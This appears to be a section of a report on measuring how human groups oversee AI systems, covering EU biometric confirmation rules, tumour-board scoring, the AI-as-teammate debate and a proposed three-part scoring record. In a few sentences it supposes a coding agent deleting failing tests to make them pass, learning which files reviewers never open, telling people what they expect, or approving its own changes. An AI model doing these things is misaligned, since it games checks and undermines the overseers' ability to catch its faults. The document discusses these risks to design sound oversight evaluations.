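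Most groups started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI system's, but soon found this inefficient. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI system but went back to old grading habits because of how the answers were laid out. A process measure that counted the answers each person had read would have given this mistake a high score. After some reflection, the groups preferred to focus on cases where an error was more likely or would matter more, such as unusual answers and students who had narrowly failed.

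All four groups wanted social contact during the work, but only the two computer science groups wanted to discuss the AI system's answers with other overseers. One of these groups designed a "Board of Shame" for funny or odd answers. The psychology groups wanted the AI system to be better company, and their designs added a human-like chatbot or a dancing penguin. The evidence that overseers want to work with their peers therefore comes from six students, whose motive was partly entertainment.

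A shared board could still help overseers notice repeated errors. If an AI system makes the same strange error once in each of three overseers' piles, each overseer may think it is a one-off. An evaluator could test for this by planting one copy of a fault in each pile and checking whether the group recognises the pattern. Correcting all three copies would show good taskwork, but recognising that they are the same fault would also take teamwork.

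Faas and colleagues collected experiences and designs, not detection rates, so they can't show that talking to peers would help anyone find more errors. One participant felt less lonely and safer making decisions because responsibility for the result was shared. But the experiments on social loafing suggest that sharing responsibility can also make people check less.

### Two confirmations under EU law

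The EU's AI Act requires a second overseer for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027.

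The word "separately" means that the two people must verify the match independently, not that they must cooperate. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. Such a log proves that two people confirmed the match, but not that the second person looked at the face rather than only at the first person's verdict.

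Suppose two people check each match, and each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If the second person always copies the first, both will confirm 20%, but the log will look equally good. But independence also means that if each person confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm only 81% of them, so the police might miss more of the people they are looking for.

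An evaluator can check whether two people make errors independently by planting false matches. If each person confirms 20% of them and both confirm 12%, their errors are clearly related, since independent errors would overlap on only about 4%. Some pairs of faces might fool almost anyone, or the second person might be relying on the first. To find out, the evaluator could hide the first verdict from the second person in a random half of the cases. If the joint error rate falls when the verdict is hidden, the second person was probably relying on it. If it stays the same, the faces are the more likely cause.

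Cooperation becomes useful after both people have checked a match separately. If the system keeps confusing the same two brothers, the people who verify its matches should tell each other and whoever maintains it. An evaluator could therefore score the pair on how independently they check each match and how well they communicate about patterns across matches. Rewarding them for talking as much as possible would undermine the independence the rule is meant to secure.

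### Scoring a tumour board case by case

AI review committees could learn from tumour boards, the meetings in which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses recommend treatment for cancer patients. Like an AI committee, a tumour board brings together people who each hold part of the information. In 2011, Lamb and colleagues published an observation tool for these meetings, and a version of it became known as MDT-MODe. (MDT stands for multidisciplinary team.)

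An observer scores each patient's case from 1 to 5 on two sets of items. One set covers the quality of the information presented, including the patient's history, scans, pathology results, other illnesses, social circumstances and wishes. The other covers how well the chair and each discipline contributed to the discussion. The observer can also record whether the board reached a decision.

The observer scores every case separately, and a board may discuss dozens of patients in one meeting, so there are soon enough scores to see a pattern. Each discipline also has its own score, so the observer can see if the nurses never get to speak, even when the average is good.

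However, the two sets of items do not correspond to taskwork and teamwork. If nobody presents the pathology results, the score is low whether the laboratory had not finished its analysis, which is a taskwork problem, or the pathologist had the results and did not mention them, which is a teamwork problem. Members' private notes from before the meeting would show which it was.

The following adaptation for a committee that reviews an AI tool is a suggestion, not a validated instrument.

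| Item | What the observer scores | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Whether the override rates and incident reports are complete and correctly analysed | Taskwork |
| Changes | Whether the designer mentions recent software updates before the vote | Teamwork |
| Context | Whether the clinicians point out changes in the mix of patients | Teamwork |
| People affected | Whether anyone presents the views or complaints of patients | Taskwork in collecting them, teamwork in presenting them |
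| Contributions | Whether each member who had relevant information gave it | Teamwork |
| Decision | Whether the committee names a person and a date for carrying it out | Teamwork |

The observer should mark "no opportunity" if a member had nothing relevant to add. Otherwise, members could raise their scores by repeating what everyone knows.

### Is combining knowledge taskwork or teamwork?

Some of a committee's most valuable work, such as connecting facts that different members report, doesn't fit easily into the last column of that table. For example, the designer may report a software update and a radiologist may report more missed bleeds, and somebody then realises that the update caused the misses.

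Fiore, DiazGranados and Hartley (2026), in *Transdisciplinary team science*, call this knowledge integration and class it as taskwork. They also cite earlier research in which teamwork enables people to integrate knowledge across disciplines. The two views are compatible, since good teamwork can make a task easier without being part of it. An evaluator should score sharing and combining separately, because communication training is unlikely to help much if a committee shares every fact but fails to connect them. That committee may need a better way of laying out the evidence, such as a timeline that shows updates and errors together.

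Fiore and colleagues tried to measure both teamwork and taskwork in a training programme for 36 graduate students. Half came from the natural and marine sciences, and the rest from engineering, design, social science, law and policy. Each student drew up a framework for studying a coastal flooding or resilience problem from their own discipline's viewpoint, and teams then tried to merge their members' frameworks into one. The students rated their own teamwork in a survey on topics such as communication, adapting to new information and learning from one another, while independent experts evaluated the scientific output. The two sets of ratings were correlated, and students reported that their ability to collaborate had improved.

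Different people gave the two ratings, which rules out a single rater's halo effect. However, 36 students make up only a few teams, and the students may have known how well their proposals were going. Fiore and colleagues also used the survey to give teams feedback and guide their reflection, so higher ratings later could mean that students cooperated better or that they had learned what counts as good cooperation on the survey.

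Their design would be fairly easy to copy. Members of an AI review committee could each write a short assessment of the evidence before meeting, then write one together. Outside experts could score all the assessments without knowing which are joint. If the joint assessment only lists the members' separate points, the committee has shared information without integrating it. Fiore and colleagues also point out that students can come to believe they are good at collaborating when teachers grade only the results of their group projects. A review committee that gets feedback only on its results could make the same mistake.

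### When nobody learns whether the decision was right

The greatest difficulty in applying these methods to AI review is getting feedback. An airline crew in a simulator knows within minutes whether it has handled an engine fire. A tumour board can find out within weeks whether the patient received the treatment it recommended. It may take years to see how well the treatment worked, and nobody learns what another treatment would have done.

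An AI committee may get little feedback on whether its decisions were right. If it suspends a safe tool, the tool makes no more errors, so the decision looks right. If it keeps a tool that fails to detect bleeds, the misses may never be discovered. Members could therefore make poor decisions for years while growing more confident.

One remedy is to keep a suspended tool running without showing its output to clinicians. The hospital can then compare its reports with the final diagnoses to see what would have happened. This works for a tool that reads scans, but less well for one whose advice changes what people do. If a tool recommends treatments, for example, the hospital can't observe how patients would have responded to treatments they never received.

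Another method is to replay old incidents. Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control case includes replay tools for this kind of investigation. An evaluator could give a committee the evidence that was available on a certain date, ask for a decision, and compare it with what investigators later discovered. Members who remember the incident would have to sit out. Investigators can study only the incidents they know about, so a committee could do well on replays and still be poor at noticing faults that have never caused a visible accident.

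Review committees also make few decisions. One that makes two a month makes 24 a year, so a score based on a year's decisions would be about as imprecise as one based on 20 seeded faults. Scoring the discussion as well gives the evaluator more data, since each decision might yield half a dozen ratings. But ratings from the same meeting tend to rise and fall together, so six of them provide considerably less information than six independent observations.

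## When the AI system is not a member of the team

An oversight group consists of people, but many researchers would also count the AI system as a member of the team. An evaluator has to decide whether to count it before scoring anything. Under the 1997 definition by Bowers, Braun and Morgan, asking a machine to justify its output is taskwork, but the same question is teamwork if the machine is a teammate.

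### The case for a teammate

Research on human-autonomy teaming treats people and AI systems that work together as one unit. *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025) defines such a team as two or more members who work interdependently towards a common goal, including at least one autonomous agent with a unique role and significant agency. An AI agent that writes tests for a program, runs them and chooses what to repair has both a role and significant agency, while a spelling checker has a role but hardly any agency.

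In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a committee advising on military AI argues that team membership depends on what a member does and contributes. A soldier may rely heavily on a rifle, helmet or map, but the committee does not count these as team members because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding of the task. It accepts that animals can be members, since armies have long worked with them. People who report separately to the same officer and receive separate orders are not a team, even though they are all human.

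The committee also argues that more capable technology needs more coordination, and that teammates can back each other up. But it does not want AI systems to be equal teammates. A system can belong to the team without having a person's authority or responsibilities, and most researchers in the field agree that a human should be in charge. In 2022 the committee judged that AI systems fell well short of good teammates, and it recommended the idea of AI teammates partly as a target for designers.

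Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, describing AI agents as active collaborators that plan several steps, explain their reasoning and revise their own work. They warn that people who see such agents as static tools will underuse them.

### The case for a tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling an AI system a "teammate". According to the National Academies, he asked in 2021 whether designers can deliver a perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names such as supertools, tele-bots and active appliances, which make it clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control.

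Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021) describe three arguments against counting an AI system as a team member, drawn from Shneiderman and from a 2007 paper by Groom and Nass. They reject all three, despite titling their paper *There is No “AI” in Teams*.

- People expect a teammate to be human-like, and will not accept a machine that falls short. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that a system can present its limits frankly and need not pass for a person.
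- Trust requires that both sides can lose something, and a machine cannot. They reply that an AI system can estimate how reliable its colleagues are, and that it is vulnerable in the sense that it may need their work to finish its own.
- AI systems are too inflexible. They reply that a teammate only has to be flexible within its task.

The reply about trust is the weakest, because a system can depend on people without trusting them. A printer, for example, can't finish its work if nobody fills the paper tray.

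Carter-Browne and colleagues accept that some AI systems are only tools. They require a team to have at least two people, and the AI system to communicate with more than one of them. They treat a voice assistant that obeys anyone's commands as a shared resource rather than a member. A member must be able to act without explicit orders and have an "independent and shareable view of team goals" so it can point out when an order conflicts with those goals.

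### What researchers have called a team

Much of the research on human-AI teams would not meet such conditions. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 54 experiments from papers published up to April 2025 by comparing how team members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. The largest of its five main types, with 18 experiments, is the "AI Assistant", in which the system usually makes a recommendation and a person decides. In one experiment, an AI model suggested what an image showed, such as a church or a breed of dog, and the person gave the team's answer.

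Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI in such a pair is more than a tool. If a team had to include an AI system that has unique capabilities and that people perceive as a teammate, 25 of the 54 experiments would not qualify.

An overseer who accepts or rejects an AI system's output is in much the same position as the person in an AI Assistant experiment, so the studies that most resemble oversight are among those where the word "team" fits worst. None of the 54 experiments had a leader from outside the team, which is roughly an overseer's role. Some had several people and others had several AI systems, but none had several of both, so an evaluator can learn little from them about a committee that oversees a group of agents.

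In *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) asked which properties of good human teams also fit teams with AI. They invited 50 researchers to discuss properties from a questionnaire for human teams. Only 15 then filled in the survey, and five people judged each property, so the results are closer to expert opinion than to measurement.

Eight properties seemed important to all five judges and were easy to apply: clear membership, interdependence, the right size, diversity, a clear purpose, a consequential purpose, room for judgement, and norms of behaviour. Coaching and rewards fitted poorly. Participants wondered whether a software update counts as a change of membership, a question relevant to an oversight group whose AI tool changes every month.

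The participants also rated four example teams. A shepherd with dogs scored 4.4 out of 5 for interdependence, while three human-AI teams (with warehouse robots, a film recommender and a research assistant) scored between 2.0 and 2.8. Participants explained that the people could do their jobs without the AI, while the AI could do nothing on its own.

### Agents that work for hours

That explanation dates from 2023, and Schelble's remark that AI struggles with teamwork rests on a study from 2018. AI agents now work for hours without help, and groups of them divide up large jobs. They can easily meet Schelble's two criteria. Because they can ask for missing information, report that two instructions conflict and replace a plan that isn't working, the argument from inflexibility is now much weaker, and "mere tool" no longer describes what these systems can do.

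Shneiderman's concern about control, however, becomes more serious as the systems improve, because someone who wrongly assumes that a six-hour run went as intended may have six hours of work to undo. Lou and colleagues, who favour treating agents as teammates, also point out that an AI system cannot take full responsibility for a decision and may mislead people by going along with what they expect.

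Much of the dispute disappears once an evaluator asks *which* team the system belongs to. A programmer and an AI agent may be a team when they build a website together. The two reviewers who check the agent's code before its release are a different group. Similarly, an accountant can be a valued colleague of everyone in a firm without being a member of the team that audits the accounts.

An AI system that helps with oversight is harder to classify. Suppose a second AI model reads everything the coding agent writes and flags suspicious changes for the two reviewers. This monitor has its own role and depends on the reviewers to act on its warnings, so it is more like a team member than the coding agent is. But the reviewers also have to check the monitor, especially if it tends to miss the coding agent's faults, which makes them both its teammates and its overseers.

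The monitor also complicates the outcome score. Schelble warns that an AI teammate's actions should not dominate measures of the team's performance. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 seeded faults and the reviewers only forward its warnings, the group scores 90% even though none of them detected a fault.

### How a label changes the scores

Calling the AI system a teammate can change a group's scores even when nobody behaves differently. Suppose two pairs of reviewers each oversee a coding agent, and a rater watches each session for 30 occasions that call for a particular action. Ten of these actions involve the other reviewer, such as passing on a suspicion. Ten involve the code, such as recognising a faulty line, and ten involve the agent, such as asking it to justify a change or comparing its report with the log of what it did.

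| | Pair A | Pair B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions towards the other reviewer | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Actions on the code | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Actions towards the agent | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **If the agent is a tool** | | |
| Teamwork | 40% | 70% |
| Taskwork | 85% | 60% |
| **If the agent is a teammate** | | |
| Teamwork | 65% | 55% |
| Taskwork | 80% | 80% |

Pair B has much better teamwork if the agent counts as a tool, but Pair A has better teamwork if it counts as a teammate. An organisation that calls the agent a teammate could therefore mistakenly send Pair B on a communication course instead of Pair A. Pair A's reviewers seldom tell each other anything, but their skill in dealing with the agent hides this.

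Knowledge tests have the same weakness. The question "In which patients does the tool miss the most bleeds?" is about the task if the tool is equipment. The National Academies use a 1993 definition by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse that explicitly places the limitations of equipment under taskwork. However, Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend that members of a human-AI team share knowledge of each other's strengths and weaknesses, which would make the same question about the team.

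Keeping strictly to the 1997 definition does not solve the problem. Fiore and Wiltshire (2016) point out in *Technology as Teammate* that technology can support taskwork or teamwork. Data analysis software supports taskwork, for example, while a shared display of the team's plan supports teamwork. Similarly, a reviewer who types a warning to her colleague in the agent's shared log is using a machine for teamwork. A rater who counts this as taskwork because the reviewer used a machine will underrate her teamwork.

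### The five components

The five components of teamwork that Salas and colleagues proposed can all describe how overseers work with each other, but none fully applies to the overseers' relationship with the system they watch.

| Component | Between the overseers | Between the overseers and the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team leadership | Holds: someone assigns the checks and sets expectations | In part: people set the system's task and limits |
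| Mutual performance monitoring | Holds: reviewers look for each other's slips | One way: people monitor the system |
| Backup behaviour | Holds: a reviewer with spare time takes over some of a colleague's files | Mostly one way: people take over what the system can't handle, and should report it |
| Adaptability | Holds: reviewers divide the work differently after an update | In part: people adjust their checks to the system, and need to watch how it adjusts to them |
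| Team orientation | Holds: members take each other's views into account | Does not hold |

**Leadership.** Salas and colleagues describe a good leader as someone who coordinates people, motivates them and creates a positive atmosphere. An overseer can give an AI agent instructions but doesn't have to maintain its morale. The more practical risk is that the agent's output ends up directing the overseers' work, although nobody decided that it should. If reviewers always start with the agent's own summary of its work, the summary will largely determine where they look.

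**Monitoring.** A coding agent could help by pointing out that a reviewer has approved the wrong file. But the reviewers can't let the agent judge whether their checking is thorough enough. It may also be unwise to give the agent access to their review logs, because it could learn which files nobody opens.

Salas and colleagues note that mutual monitoring is hard to measure because researchers have no accepted way to tell whether people are watching each other when no errors occur. Monitoring a machine is easier to record. The Berlin experiments, for example, tracked which readings people opened while the automated system made no mistakes.

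According to Salas and colleagues, team members can back each other up by giving feedback, by helping, or by finishing a task for someone who has too much to do. Overseers can do all of this for an AI system, and a rater might be impressed. But if they repair the same fault every day without reporting it, the system's designers may never learn about it.

Backup is worse when the agent takes over work from the people reviewing it. For example, two overworked reviewers might let the agent approve its own minor changes. A rater should reward people for shifting work to a teammate with spare capacity, but shifting approval to the agent removes the check on those changes.

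**Adaptability.** A system that learns from rejected work may make fewer faults, or it may make faults that its reviewers are less likely to notice. Rejections would fall either way. To test whether the reviewers had become worse at finding errors, evaluators could seed the work with faults that the system did not help produce. Outside experts could also look for faults in a sample of the approved work.

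**Team orientation** is an attitude, a preference for working with others and using what they contribute. Participants in Dell'Anna and colleagues' study had trouble applying such human terms to AI, and one said that non-humans "lack intrinsic motivation toward team success". Enjoying work with an AI agent doesn't qualify a reviewer to oversee it.

### When a high score is bad news

Salas and colleagues argue that without enough trust, team members waste energy "protecting, checking, and inspecting each other". But an overseer's job is to check and inspect the AI system's work. So if an evaluator used a trust questionnaire designed for human teams and counted the AI system as a member, a group that approved all of the system's work without reading it could get the highest score.

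Shared goals cause a similar problem. Lou and colleagues observe that research on teams assumes that members have common values and work towards the same objectives. Overseers cannot assume this of an AI system, because part of their work is to find out whether it does what the organisation wants. Lou and colleagues add that people often struggle to state their goals explicitly. An agent told to make every test pass might delete the tests that fail. It might also describe the team's goal perfectly when asked, so a rater could not treat that answer as proof that it shares the goal.

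Defenders of the teammate view can reply that good teammates don't trust each other blindly either. The National Academies list appropriate trust among their conditions for a successful human-AI team, along with people's ability to predict the system's behaviour, make good decisions using its input and control it in time. On this view, people who match their trust to the system's reliability are showing good teamwork.

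Such matching can make a large difference. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a website's code. Of the 900 routine changes, 2% are faulty, and of the 100 that affect the login system, 20% are faulty, which makes 38 faults in total. The reviewers have time to check 190 changes, and each check reveals any fault in the change. If they choose changes at random, they will find about seven faults. If they check all the login changes and 90 of the routine ones, they will find about 22.

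Good trust matches a system's reliability, but questionnaires typically measure how much people trust a system, not how well their trust fits it. To match their trust to its reliability, people need to know its fault rates, and checking is often the only way to learn them. If reviewers never look at routine changes, they won't notice when the share of faulty ones rises from 2% to 10%. They therefore have to check some of the work they trust the system to do well.

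Trust also involves more than reliability. Salas and colleagues include in it the belief that teammates will protect each other's interests, and a record of accurate work doesn't establish that.

The National Academies propose the over-promise rate, the share of relevant situations in which an AI system fails to meet people's expectations. This rate comes closer to measuring the match between people's expectations and the system's performance, but people can lower it by expecting less. For example, a tool that misses a third of all bleeds meets the expectations of a radiologist who expects it to miss a third. The rate also does not count cases in which people expect too little of a good system and waste time rechecking its work.

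An evaluator would most want to test trust in situations that the system handles badly. But a National Academies committee found limited research and guidance on evaluating human-AI teams at the limits of the AI's capabilities, as reported in its chapter on human-systems integration (designing systems with their users in mind), *HSI Processes and Measures of Human-AI Team Collaboration and Performance* (2022).

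### Cohesion and independence

Cohesion among the overseers can also both help and hurt their work. Salas and colleagues define cohesion as attraction to a particular team, whereas team orientation is a general preference for working in teams. They see a cohesive and trusting climate as a precondition for mutual monitoring. Without it, people may take a correction as an attack and respond in kind, with each exchange making the next one worse. A junior reviewer in such a group may well decide that pointing out a senior colleague's mistake isn't worth the trouble.

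But people who value their place in a group may also be reluctant to disagree with it, and may adopt a colleague's judgment instead of forming their own. Even occasional copying can make a group miss many more faults. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, all three will miss 2.7% of them. If the other two copy the first reviewer in a quarter of cases, the group will miss 9.5%. How often cohesion leads to copying in real oversight groups is unknown.

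Team orientation may threaten independence less. Salas and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Driskell and Salas in which team-oriented people considered their teammates' input more often when deciding what to do. These people did not always accept the input as correct, and they became better at detecting errors. Salas and colleagues also warn against having members who all understand the work identically, because the team then has fewer alternatives to choose from.

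An oversight group therefore needs members who listen to each other but still reach their own first judgement. The evaluator can check for this in the members' private notes from before the discussion, which show what a cohesion questionnaire can't. If members of close-knit groups tend to miss the same faults, while members of other groups miss different ones on the same material, cohesion may be making members' judgements less independent.

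### A record in three parts

One possible fix is to score interactions with the AI system separately, rather than as teamwork or taskwork. The scheme below is this report's own proposal, not an established instrument. Its examples involve two reviewers who oversee a coding agent.

| Part of the record | What counts | What should not raise the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work among the people | Dividing the files, passing on suspicions, settling who may stop the agent | Agreement, or the amount of talk |
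| Work on the overseen task | Recognising a faulty change and judging how serious it is | The number of files opened |
| Dealings with the AI system | Giving clear instructions, comparing the agent's report with its log, checking more where it is less reliable, stopping it in time | Liking or trusting the agent |

A rater needs a rule for sorting actions into teamwork among the people, taskwork, and dealings with the AI. An action is teamwork if it is meant for a colleague, even if the message passes through a machine. It is taskwork if a reviewer would do the same thing with code by an unknown programmer. It is a dealing with the AI if it depends on which AI system produced the code, or on being able to instruct or stop that system. For example, reading a line and seeing that it is wrong is taskwork, but choosing to read it because this agent often gets login code wrong is a dealing with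 the AI.

For the third part, an evaluator could start from the conditions for meaningful human control set out by Boardman and Butcher (2019), whom the National Academies cite. A person must have freedom of choice, be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation and be able to predict what the system will do. Some of these conditions depend on the organisation or the software, so reviewers shouldn't lose marks for failing to stop an agent that has no stop button.

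With this record, Pair A scores 4, 8 and 9 out of 10, and Pair B scores 7, 8 and 4, whether or not the agent is called a team member. Pair A's reviewers need to talk to each other more, and Pair B's need to learn how to question the agent. However, each score is based on fewer observations. With ten occasions and a true rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, so even the gap between 4 and 7 could easily be due to chance.

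Two studies offer some indirect support for a separate third score. Riedl and Weidmann found that people's ability to solve problems with an AI model was partly distinct from their ability to solve them alone, although the participants used the model rather than overseeing it. In the bomb-disposal experiment with AI advisers, players' ratings of their own teamwork depended on their results, but their trust in the adviser hardly did.

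A direct test of the record would give better evidence. An experimenter could show raters the same recordings, tell half of them that the agent is a teammate and the other half that it is a tool, and have all of them score the recordings on both the two-part and the three-part forms. If the three-part record works, the label should change the two-part scores much more than the three-part scores.

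Another test would replace the agent with one that has different weaknesses. The reviewers' checking habits would be out of date, so their score for dealing with the AI should fall until they learn where the new agent goes wrong. Their score for working with each other should barely change. If all three scores fell together, the record would probably be measuring something more general, such as how difficult the session was.

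The third score would also have to make predictions of how many faults a group catches more accurate than the other two scores alone allow. Testing that would take dozens of groups. If the third score didn't improve the predictions, the evaluator could go back to counting dealings with the AI as taskwork, as the 1997 definition implies, and continue to do so even if the organisation started calling the AI a colleague.
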